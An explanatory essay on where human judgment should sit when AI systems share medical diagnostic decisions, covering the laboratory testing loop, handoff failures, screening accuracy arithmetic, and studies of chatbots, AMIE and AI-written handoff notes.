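# Where human judgment should sit when AI systems share high-stakes decisions

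## How a test result becomes a decision

Human oversight of an AI system means having people monitor the system and step in when its output could cause harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it makes those harms rarer or less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems, but a designer still has to decide how to divide the work between the person and the system. A doctor could examine the patient and let software interpret the scan, or interpret the scan alone and then use software to check for mistakes. Medicine has unusually good evidence on this choice because researchers can show people and AI systems the same scans, slides or heart tracings and compare their answers with what the patient turned out to have.

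The *reader* of a test is the person or AI system that interprets it. Reading is a late step in a longer sequence, and even a correct reading can have no effect.

### The brain-to-brain loop

Laboratory specialists call that sequence the "brain-to-brain loop". The pathologist George Lundberg described it in a 1981 article as nine steps: ordering, collection, identification, transportation, preparation, analysis, reporting, interpretation and action. The loop starts when the treating clinician thinks a test would help and closes when the same clinician acts on the result. Lundberg (2023), in *The Origin and Evolution of Critical Laboratory Values*, recalls that most laboratory staff had taken "test" to mean the analysis alone. Under the new definition, a test failed if any step broke down. The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) applies much the same sequence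 to medical imaging.

A death in 1969 strongly influenced this rethinking. The Los Angeles County–University of Southern California Medical Center admitted a young man in a coma after someone found him in a downtown hallway. He had a cut on his scalp, so he went to the neurosurgical service, and doctors ordered a blood count, a urine test and serum electrolytes. Lundberg (2010) notes in *Why a lab test is more than a numerical result* that the treating clinician usually orders tests, though a patient or another professional can. The order already contains a guess about what might be wrong.

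A nurse or technician then collects the specimen. Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues (2020), in *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, describe how much depends on this step. The collector should confirm the patient's identity with at least two identifiers, label the tube in the patient's presence, and record whether the patient has eaten or taken any drugs. Such facts from outside the test itself are *contextual information*, and whoever reads the result later may have no other way of getting them. Mishaps matter for the same reason. If potassium EDTA, an additive in some tubes, gets into the wrong sample, the analysis will show falsely high potassium and falsely low calcium.

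The analysis of the Los Angeles man's blood went well. Every result was normal except his glucose, which was 6 milligrams per 100 millilitres. A healthy fasting value is roughly 70 to 100. Glucose that low can cause coma and then brain damage, but a doctor who knows about it can correct it in minutes.

Radiologists and pathologists send back an interpretation of a test, while laboratories often send back a number and leave the ordering doctor to interpret it. Laposata (2014), in *New Role for Medical Laboratory Scientists*, thinks leaving this to the ordering doctor is a mistake for complex tests, and cites preliminary survey data suggesting that doctors get little training for it. US medical students in the survey spent an average of nine hours learning laboratory medicine, compared with 60 to 300 hours on anatomic pathology.

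The printed results reached the ward within two hours. The house officers were busy with several other very ill patients and did not notice the results, and nobody on the ward passed them on. An intern saw the glucose value the next morning and treated the man at once, but the brain damage was irreversible and he died soon afterwards.

The result was correct and ready soon enough, so a more accurate reader would not have saved him. The failure was in the *handoff*, the passing of a case and its information from one person or system to the next. The hospital responded with a short list of life-threatening values. When a result fell on the list, laboratory staff had to verify it and telephone a responsible person, who agreed to find a doctor able to act on it. Staff could not leave a message, and they recorded the times and names.

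The next step after receiving a result is action, and Lundberg observes that the most common action is none. Doing nothing is often the right choice, but it makes the last part of the loop hard to audit, because the record can be equally blank whether a doctor decided to wait or nobody opened the result. Lundberg later added a tenth step, the patient's outcome. Plebani and Lippi (2011), in *Closing the brain-to-brain loop in laboratory testing*, argue that without feedback on outcomes the loop stays open and the people in it cannot correct their errors, most of which arise outside the laboratory analysis itself.

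Follow-up may also fall to a clinician who never ordered the test. UCSF's *Systems-Based Approaches to Diagnostic Excellence*, a 2025 primer, recommends systems that find abnormal results with no follow-up and alert a doctor. *Bringing the clinical laboratory into the strategy to advance diagnostic excellence* (Lubin, Astles and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, SureNet, which Kaiser Permanente in Southern California built. It began with patients whose blood tests suggested poor kidney function and who had gone 90 days without follow-up. Staff reached and retested 6,981 people from a group of 12,396, and 1,550 of those retested had chronic kidney disease.

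### Where AI systems enter

AI systems can now take on part of the work at nearly every stage.

| Stage | Who usually acts | Possible role for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Patient with a symptom; ordering clinician | Raise an alert from a smartwatch; take the history |
| Collection | Nurse or technician | Record data from a wearable device |
| Analysis | Technician | Measure or mark up an image |
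| Reading | Specialist reader or ordering clinician | Read alongside a person, or alone |
| Reporting | Specialist reader | Draft the report |
| Receipt | Ordering clinician; patient | Notify someone of an urgent result |
| Action | Treating clinician, with the patient | Propose a plan |
| Follow-up | Follow-up clinician, often in primary care | Search records for results without follow-up |

Where an AI system enters the process largely determines what is left for the person to do. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives contrasting examples. A smartwatch alert about an abnormal heart rhythm can start the process, and the clinician then has to decide whether an alert from that device, in that patient, justifies a test. Software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans can lead radiologists to read the high-risk scans sooner, but the radiologists still read the scans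 themselves. IDx-DR, a system for diabetic eye disease, makes the diagnosis itself, and no clinician reads the image afterwards.

More recently, AI systems have entered diagnosis by interviewing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) recounts earlier simulated consultations in which one such system, AMIE, took the patient's history and then ended the conversation. It sent its list of possible diagnoses and its management plan only to an overseeing physician.

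A 2014 federal rule lets patients in the United States get test results directly from the laboratory, as Lubin and colleagues note. The first person to receive a result may therefore have no training in what it means.

### Four kinds of judgment

People who want to "keep human judgment" in a medical decision can mean different things, because "judgment" can refer to collecting facts, interpreting them, checking an interpretation, or choosing an action.

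One of Laposata's examples has all four. A patient is due for surgery, and a screening test shows that the patient's blood is slow to clot. Someone has to decide which further facts to collect. The treating doctor orders 13 tests and still has no diagnosis, while a team of specialists needs only seven. Those seven results indicate a shortage of clotting factor XII. To check that interpretation, a clinician would ask the National Academies' questions about any leading diagnosis: whether it explains the signs and symptoms, whether it fits what else is known about the patient, and whether one diagnosis is enough. A shortage of factor XII slows clotting in the test but doesn't make the patient prone to bleed, so the surgeon can act on the diagnosis by operating without a plasma transfusion.

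The choice of treatment depends on things a scan can't show, such as the harm that treating or waiting could do and what the patient wants. The National Academies describe a 90-year-old practising lawyer with a new 1.5-centimetre nodule in the lung. Cancer was likely and a biopsy was dangerous at that age, so the radiation oncologists were comfortable treating without one. A fitter 50-year-old with an identical scan would probably have had the biopsy.

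When the four kinds of work are split up, an omission in one can carry over into the others, and this is easy to overlook. AMIE's overseeing physician can judge whether the diagnosis follows from the history, but the history consists of answers to the questions AMIE asked. If AMIE never asked about a recent trip or a new drug, both the interpretation and the physician's check lack that information.

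### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose a screening programme tests 1,000 people, 10 of whom have the disease. An AI system gives each scan a score and flags every scan above a cut-off, its *threshold*. The results look like this:

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Cleared | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill people whom a reader flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of well people whom a reader clears, here 891 of 990, also 90%. Even with both at 90%, 99 of the 108 flagged people are well, so a flagged person has about an 8% chance of being ill.

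The reason is that the disease is rare. A tenth of 990 well people is a much larger number than nine tenths of 10 ill ones. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule, with prevalence standing for the share of tested people who are ill:

chance of illness after a flag = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the numbers above, that is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083. If the same system were used at a specialist clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients were ill, it would flag 450 ill people and 50 well ones, so nine in ten flags would be right. The share of correct flags rises only because more of the patients are ill. The National Academies mention studies in which clinicians took a false positive HIV screening test in a low-risk patient as a sign of infection, and their report uses the term base-rate neglect for ignoring how common a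 disease is.

*Recall* means calling a screened person back for further tests. If the programme recalls everyone with a flag, 99 healthy people get a worrying letter. A higher threshold would spare some of them but miss more of the people who are ill. If sensitivity fell to 80% and specificity rose to 95%, the system would flag 8 ill people and about 50 healthy ones, so roughly 14% of flags would be right. The number of ill people given a clear result would rise from one to two.

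Laboratories usually decide whether a result is abnormal by comparing it with results from healthy people, which sets off constant alerts in hospitals, where most patients are sick. Lubin and colleagues report that when some laboratories switched to ranges based on hospital patients, specificity rose from 61% to 79% and the share of alerts that were correct rose from 11% to 28%, but sensitivity fell from 85% to 77%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss an abnormality than to raise a false alarm.

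Overall accuracy hides all of this. A reader that cleared all 1,000 people would be right 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the system in the table, but it would miss everyone who was ill.

All these numbers also depend on a *reference standard*, the best available evidence of who is ill, which researchers use to score the readers. For a flagged person, it might be a biopsy. Nobody takes biopsies from the 892 people with a clear result, so researchers generally have to wait to see who falls ill. If the one missed patient moves abroad and drops out of the records, researchers will count nine ill people, all of them flagged, and report a sensitivity of 100%.

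### What a human check needs

Now suppose a doctor reviews the 108 flagged scans before anyone gets a letter. The doctor can clear many of the 99 healthy people, but may also wrongly clear one of the nine who are sick, and cannot find the missed patient, whose scan was not flagged. Reviewing only the flagged scans can therefore raise specificity but never sensitivity. To find the missed patient, someone would also have to read the other 892 scans and notice what the AI system did not.

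A human check makes a decision safer only if the checker has the information, independence, time and authority to change the outcome. The designer's task is to find an arrangement that provides all four.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list of what a person needs in order to avert a harm: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention) and the intention to reduce the risk. The paper argues for these conditions conceptually and does not measure how often real overseers meet them, but the list fits the 1969 case well. The house officers had the power to give glucose and presumably wanted to, but they did not know that the patient needed it and were too busy to find out.

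Time is probably the condition for good human review that organisations find easiest to neglect. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, lists workload among the things that can weaken human review, along with incomplete information, badly placed approval points and *automation bias* (giving an AI system's output more weight than it deserves). According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve each decision is the strongest but slowest form of control, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Careful reviewers can resist that, but doing so takes more time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians raised only one minor concern across 24 cases with AI-drafted reports, but still felt they had to check every report in full because skipping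 the wrong part could harm a patient.

The independence of a check depends on what the checker knows and when they learn it. The oversight procedure in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, begins with establishing the answer independently. A doctor who sees the AI system's verdict first may look for reasons to agree with it, which would make the second opinion much less useful than it seems.

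An overseer can lack authority even when the job description grants it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to make a difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or taking an action that the workplace disregards by default. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Lundberg had faced a similar problem as a laboratory director. Any break in the loop counted as a "lab error", even one that happened far from the laboratory, so he took charge of as much of the process as he could.

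## Finding where information is lost between people and systems

The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Diagnostic Safety Toolkit* (2022), written for teaching hospitals, opens with an illustrative case. A 43-year-old woman with ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel inflammation, goes into hospital during a flare. Doctors perform a colonoscopy, biopsy a polyp and send her home two days later, on a Sunday. Her discharge summary states that the biopsy result is pending. Two weeks later she sees her usual gastroenterologist, who works in a different health system and continues her treatment. After six months she starts bleeding, and a second colonoscopy finds cancer. Nobody had given her the first biopsy result, and she "thought no news was good news", so she asks about it only after the cancer is found.

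### Tracing a case

In the toolkit, hospital staff consider what would happen to the same patient in their own system, and then map the process. An auditor can trace a real case similarly. At each handoff, the auditor writes down what the sender knew, what the sender passed on, and what the receiver opened and when. The auditor can then identify omissions (facts the sender knew but didn't pass on), distortions (facts that changed along the way), and, from the times, delays. The time of opening matters because a message can arrive promptly and still have no effect, like the glucose result in the 1969 case.

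For the woman with colitis, the record might start like this:

| Handoff | What to compare | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopist to pathologist | Procedure notes; request sent with the specimen | The request leaves out the colitis |
| Pathologist to hospital doctor | Date of the report; date someone opened it | The report arrives after discharge and stays unopened |
| Hospital to gastroenterologist | Discharge summary; final report | "Pending" never becomes a result |
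| Gastroenterologist to patient | Clinic notes; what the patient remembers | The patient takes silence as good news |

The toolkit doesn't establish which of these happened. One traced case can't show how common a fault is, so an auditor also needs counts from many cases.

### What imaging requests leave out

Information can be lost before anyone reads the image. In *It's all in the history*, Davies, George and colleagues (2018) checked 1,548 imaging requests for adult inpatients and emergency patients over seven days. When a patient had relevant medical or surgical history, only 49% of requests included it. Emergency departments included it less often than wards did (40% against 53%), and requests for plain X-rays included it less often than requests for CT, MRI or ultrasound (42% against 67%). About three quarters of all requests included a specific question.

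*Clinical radiology*, a study at a hospital in India, gives a rough idea of how often missing history would have made a difference. For ten days in December 2016, radiologists questioned and examined patients before imaging. They added details to the requests of 332 out of 1,024 patients, and thought the details had led to a better diagnosis in 176, or 17% of all patients. One was a 28-year-old woman with severe abdominal pain. Her request didn't mention that she had missed periods, which was crucial in diagnosing a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. However, the radiologists were judging the value of their own questions, and did not measure accuracy with and without the answers.

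A request also affects which findings radiologists report. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* describes a 67-year-old man who had a CT scan after surgery for cancer of the oesophagus. The radiologists described the effects of the surgery but left out a fistula, an abnormal opening between the windpipe and the oesophagus, which the request hadn't prompted them to look for. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) includes a study of children's X-rays that measured this effect. Reports gave the position of a feeding tube in 134 of 141 cases when clinicians asked about it in the request, but in only 4 of 13 when they didn't.

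### How much history helps

Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 articles in which the same readers interpreted the same tests with and without a clinical history. The history improved accuracy overall and did not significantly reduce it in any article. The gain was smaller with patients' real histories than with plausible invented ones, so experiments with invented histories may overstate how much the history on a real test request helps.

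Castillo and colleagues reviewed 20 studies and also concluded that history helps, but the size of the benefit varied a lot:

| Images | Information added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of injured limbs | Exact site of the symptoms | 72% of readings correct | 80% correct |
| X-rays of feet, some with subtle fractures | Picture marking the site of pain | 67% sensitivity | 73% sensitivity |
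| Head CT scans | Possible stroke mentioned on the request | 38% sensitivity | 52% sensitivity |
| Brain MRI scans | Possible stroke mentioned on the request | About 95% sensitivity | About 95% sensitivity |
| Chest X-rays, various diseases | General history | No significant difference | No significant difference |

A recent stroke can be hard to see on CT and is usually much clearer on MRI, which probably explains why the same information helped with CT but not MRI. A patient's history helps most when the image is ambiguous. However, the stroke figures compare different patients, and doctors may be more likely to write "stroke" on a request when the signs are obvious. The 20 studies were also of middling quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9.

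*Radiology reporting* cautions that people may overestimate the effect of missing clinical history. It cites a 1997 experiment in which five experienced radiologists read plain X-rays with 77% accuracy without the history and 80% with it.

Ridley's *Inadequate history may not affect emergency radiology reads* reports that radiologists at Teleradiology Solutions, which reads scans remotely, reviewed more than 800 cases and found no link between an inadequate history and more frequent or more serious errors. They had hoped to show referring doctors why a good history matters. Detailed histories were less common in the cases without errors. The researchers think doctors write more about complicated patients, whose scans are also harder to read. If they are right, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the history from the difficulty of the case.

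The radiologists were also experienced, and emergency scans are usually meant to answer narrow questions, such as whether there is bleeding in the brain. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* cites an argument that remote emergency reading works well without a patient history for this reason. Assuming the same for an outpatient with vague symptoms and several old illnesses would be risky.

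### How history can mislead a reader

A clinical history helps someone reading a medical image know where to look and what to expect, but that expectation can also make a harmless shadow look like disease. In a 1981 experiment described in Castillo and colleagues' review, readers found 38% of the abnormalities on a set of chest X-rays when the history was unrelated to them and 84% when the history suggested them. They also reported nine abnormalities that weren't there, all of which the history had suggested.

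Wrong information can be worse than none. In another of the studies, radiologists reported CT scans knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, then saw the original requests and could revise their reports. Most of the changes were improvements, but five requests contained incorrect information, and in three of those cases the report became less accurate.

To limit this bias, the radiologist N. T. Griscom suggested in 2002 looking at the images first and reading the history afterwards. But this order may lose most of the benefit of having the history. In a 1994 experiment with children's X-rays, nine readers had the history before viewing, after viewing or not at all. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their accuracy was 0.745 with the history first, 0.693 with the history afterwards and 0.675 with no history. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

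*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* warns that history can seem to improve a test while making the overall judgment worse, because people may combine old and new evidence badly. A comparison of readers with and without history can't detect this problem.

Suppose that one patient in five has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 4. This patient's history is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 1. The scan shows a shadow that is three times as common in people with the disease. A doctor who combines the history and the scan correctly gets odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of disease.

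Now suppose the radiologist knows the history and lets it strengthen the wording of the report. The report then reflects both the shadow and the history, which together multiply the odds by 12. The treating doctor's odds of 1 to 1 already include the history, but the doctor doesn't realise that the report includes it too, so the doctor multiplies those odds by 12 and becomes 92% sure. To avoid counting the history twice, the doctor needs to know what the radiologist had read and how far the report depends on it. *New methods* proposes a fairer test of whether a reader should see the history, which is to compare the combined accuracy of the history and the reading when the reader knew the history and when the reader didn't.

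### Results that nobody follows up

After the reading, the result has to reach someone who will act on it. In *Frequency of Failure to Inform Patients of Clinically Significant Outpatient Test Results* (2009), Casalino, Dunham and colleagues examined records from 23 US primary care practices. For 7.1% of 1,889 abnormal results, they found no record that anyone had told the patient. The rate ranged from zero in some practices to 26% in the worst, so a practice can't assume the average applies to it.

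Electronic alerts don't necessarily solve the problem. *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. Four weeks later, 7.7% of the results had received no timely follow-up. The rate was 7.3% even when a clinician had acknowledged the alert, so a record that someone opened an alert is weak evidence that anyone acted on it.

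The same study found that follow-up was less reliable when an alert went to two clinicians than when it went to one. Each recipient may assume that the other will deal with it. A phone call from the radiologist was associated with much lower odds of missed follow-up.

Healthy Debate's *Who owns the results?*, an opinion piece by the Canadian family doctor Kathryn Andrusky, describes other ways responsibility can become unclear. A patient may take a result to a walk-in clinic where nobody knows why another doctor ordered the test. If the patient ordered the test and has no regular doctor, there may be no clinician responsible for reviewing the result. Andrusky thinks borderline results cause particular trouble. The doctor who ordered a test can often reassure the patient about a slightly abnormal value, but a doctor without the history may find it safer to order more tests. Missing information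 can therefore cause too much follow-up as well as too little. Andrusky gives no figures for how often either happens.

The best-known attempt to improve handoffs is I-PASS, a fixed structure for passing patients from one shift of doctors to the next. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points so the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

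Starmer, Spector and colleagues, in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), tested I-PASS with trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals by comparing error rates before and after its introduction. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from care fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handoffs still took roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

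When a study compares two periods, a general improvement can look like an effect of the programme. In this study, the rate of injuries that better care could not have prevented stayed almost the same, which makes it less likely that patients were simply healthier in the second period. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, and the programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign. A hospital that adopts only the five headings shouldn't expect the same results. I-PASS also covers handoffs between shifts, where both doctors are present and can ask questions, whereas a biopsy report that arrives after discharge comes without such a conversation.

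### Which loss to fix first

A simple calculation can show whether a hospital should put its effort into reading or follow-up. Suppose readers correctly identify 90% of serious findings, and doctors act on 75% of the findings that readers identify. The share that reaches treatment is the product of the two:

0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675, or 67.5%

| | Read correctly | Acted on | Reach treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
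| Now | 90% | 75% | 67.5% |
| Better reading | 95% | 75% | About 71% |
| Better follow-up | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Perfect reading | 100% | 75% | 75% |

Even a perfect reader would get only 75% of patients to treatment, fewer than a hospital could by keeping its current readers and improving follow-up.

The middle rows favor follow-up a little, since it improves by 15 percentage points and reading by only five. But improving follow-up still helps more when the hospital halves either kind of failure. Halving the misreadings brings the treatment rate to 71%, and halving the missed follow-ups brings it to about 79%. Improving reading would help more if readers were missing a third of the findings and doctors were acting on nearly all of the rest. The hospital would also need to know what each improvement costs.

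Changing one step can also affect the next. A more sensitive AI reader may find subtler problems, describe them with less certainty and raise more false alarms, so doctors might act on a smaller share of its reports. If follow-up in this example fell from 75% to 70%, 66.5% of findings would reach treatment, slightly fewer than before the AI reader improved. Measuring only the AI system's accuracy would not reveal this decline.

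### Losses between patients and chatbots

An Oxford experiment found that information was lost in both directions when members of the public consulted chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions they had in mind. Some used one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search.

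When given the full scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time, and people using them did no better at this than the control group.

In the transcripts of conversations with participants, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% of cases, compared with 95% when it had the whole scenario. Some of the difference arose because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the person added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other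 to lie down in a dark room.

In roughly half of the cases in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, people didn't include it in their answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and left people to choose among them. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than would be expected if they had chosen at random.

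A test with simulated patients would have missed much of this. When the researchers replaced the participants with another language model, it identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and its scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. All three models are now old, and the participants were acting out scenarios without the fear or pain of a real illness. Newer models may ask better questions. But Bean and colleagues point out that a higher medical exam score doesn't show that a model can get the facts from a patient, which developers need to test with people.

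In the Oxford experiment, models often had to answer with incomplete information. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) studied this situation more directly in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* by giving 21 models 29 published cases in stages. The models started with basics such as age, sex and symptoms, and later received examination findings and laboratory results, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. The models had to produce a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions worth considering), choose tests, make a final diagnosis and plan treatment.

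With all the information, the models made the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. Their failure rate on the differential diagnosis was often above 80%, but any answer that wasn't completely right counted as a failure. A model that named five of six correct conditions failed, as did a model that named all six and added a wrong one. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. The study had no doctors for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the models did worse than doctors would have. The researchers also switched off web search and optional reasoning settings, and the newest models in the test, such as Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, have since had several successors.

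The gap between the early and late stages still matters because, in a clinic, the early list determines which questions and tests come next. If a doctor or an AI system never considers a blood clot in the lung, the scan that would reveal it may never happen. The test supplied the next batch of information whatever the model had answered, so a poor early list did not harm the final diagnosis. A high score on complete cases is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would perform if it had to collect the facts itself.

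### AI systems that take the history or write the handoff

An AI system that transcribes a consultation can introduce errors before it summarises anything. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, distinguish deleted, substituted and added words from words that the system assigns to the wrong speaker. Words assigned to the wrong speaker could be hard to spot. If a doctor asks about "chest pain at night" and the transcript gives those words to the patient, the doctor's question reads as a symptom the patient reported.

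Handoff notes from emergency departments have the opposite problem, which is too much material. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), Hartman, Zhang and colleagues adapted Llama 2, a 2023 model, to write notes for patients moving from a New York emergency department to a hospital ward. Llama 2 could process only 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so a smaller model first chose which sentences to keep, and it could drop a fact before Llama 2 began writing.

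Three emergency physicians then rated the AI-written and physician-written notes for 50 patients. The AI-written notes contained incorrect information at a rate of 9.6%, versus 2.0% for the physicians' notes. Invented facts were rare, and none posed more than a mild risk. Omissions were more dangerous. In 8.7% of the ratings, a physician thought that information missing from the AI-written note could cause harm at the second most serious of five levels. No physician-written note got such a rating for missing information. The AI-written notes had scored higher than the physicians' notes on automated measures of similarity and consistency, so a hospital relying on those measures would have wrongly concluded that the AI-written notes were better.

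*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also found omissions and invented facts when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits, although the average error had little potential for harm. These models are old too, and newer ones can take in far longer records. A reviewer can still catch an invented fact by checking one sentence against the record, but catching an omission means reading the whole record, which takes much of the time the summary was meant to save.

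Google's g-AMIE, the version of AMIE that takes a history and leaves the decision to a physician, combines several of these handoffs. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested it in 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. The system, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, interviewed the patient by text without giving a diagnosis or treatment advice. It then wrote a structured note and a draft message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician could read the note and the full transcript, edit the note or the message, and approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Two other groups, one of early-career primary care physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same interviews under the same rules.

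g-AMIE collected more information than either group. It covered 64% of the "red flag" symptoms that the case writers considered important, compared with 40% and 52% for the clinicians. Good clinicians don't ask about every red flag in every case, so 100% isn't the target. But the overseeing physician had no answers about the remaining third and, in the study's interface, could not put a quick question to the patient. Several physicians complained about this in interviews afterwards.

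g-AMIE's notes also contained false or missing details at about the same rate as the clinicians' notes (12.5%, against 21% for the physicians and 14.3% for the other group). In one case the system missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A single omission had led to a distorted conclusion. The overseeing physicians were consistently able to correct such errors, perhaps because they had the transcript.

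However, the physicians' edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93% of g-AMIE's cases, and they reduced it in 22%. The final leading diagnosis was correct in 82% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 53% and 63% for the other groups. Independent physicians approved of the overseer's decision in only half of the cases. The raters and overseers may have wanted different things from a note, and none of the clinicians had trained for this unusual way of working. Even so, the good results seem to have come mostly from the interview and g-AMIE's own interpretation, and the physicians' review seems to have added little. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

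*A prospective clinical feasibility study* has since tested AMIE with real patients who had urgent concerns at a primary care practice. Supervisors followed the conversations in real time and never had to stop one for safety. This supports the safety of the interviews under close supervision, but someone would still need to compare each history with what the patient knew to measure how much information it left out.

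### What a handoff message should carry

The message that passes a result on should contain the finding, how certain it is, what information was not available, who must act and by when. For the woman with colitis, an invented message might look like this:

| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | The polyp contains precancerous cells |
| Certainty | Definite for this sample, but the sample may not include the whole polyp |
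| Not available | Earlier colonoscopy reports, which another health system holds |
| Who must act | Dr Lee, the patient's gastroenterologist, who accepted the case by phone |
| By when | Repeat colonoscopy within four weeks; the hospital will call on Friday if Dr Lee has not booked it |

People are most likely to leave out the third item, because the sender has to notice that something is missing. A radiologist can add that the request gave no surgical history. An AI system that takes a history can list the important questions it didn't ask, and one that summarises a record can list the notes it didn't process. The sender should also mention any history that influenced the reading, so that the next doctor doesn't count it twice.

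Naming one person avoids the confusion that Singh and colleagues found when alerts went to two people. But the name is useful only if the sender can reach that person. The European Society of Radiology's *ESR white paper on teleradiology* therefore recommends that remote radiologists have the referring doctor's contact details and an emergency number. It also recommends return receipts for urgent reports. A receipt confirms only delivery, so the sender still needs to set a date for checking that the patient has had the colonoscopy.

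## Deciding who is best placed to interpret a result

Even when a test result arrives on time and with its context, a hospital must decide who should interpret it. There are often several candidates, such as the doctor who ordered the test, a specialist, a trained technician or an AI system. The hospital can have them all read the same cases and count their mistakes, but flaws in how researchers set up such a comparison can determine which candidate appears most accurate.

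### What makes a comparison fair

AI systems and physicians should be compared on the same cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises an essay in the journal *JAMA* in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI systems may soon do better without doctors. One of their examples is OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, which put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The 75 cases the physicians did not see may have been easier, but even if o3 got all of them right, it was still right in about half of the other 302, so the difference in cases can't explain the gap.

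Readers also need the same information and the tools they would have at work. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator simulates a panel of doctors who work through a case step by step. The *JAMA* essay cites a test on 56 difficult cases in which the system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Doctors in a clinic look things up, so the test probably understated what they can do. When Microsoft's peer-reviewed results appeared in October 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) points out that this study was also a controlled simulation.

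An AI system can also have an unfair advantage if its training data included the test cases. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* used published picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and acknowledges this risk. The researchers doubted that GPT-4 had memorised the answers, because it got many of them wrong. Using unpublished cases avoids the problem.

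The reference standard should come from someone, or something, other than the readers. In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, senior emergency physicians and cardiologists read the same 905 heart tracings. An expert settled their disagreements, but nobody checked the tracings on which they agreed. The study therefore measured how often emergency physicians agreed with heart specialists, which can differ from how often they were right. *Competence of general practitioners in requesting and interpreting ECGs* reports that cardiologists themselves fully agreed on some diagnoses, such as an old heart attack, but not on others. A later scan of the heart's arteries would settle some of these questions better than another opinion.

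Finally, the score should reflect the decision that depends on the reading. The emergency physicians agreed with the cardiologists on major abnormalities only 66% of the time, but put 82% of the tracings in the right urgency category. A hospital deciding who can sort patients on arrival should give more weight to the 82% and to how many of the remaining patients the physicians wrongly judged able to wait.

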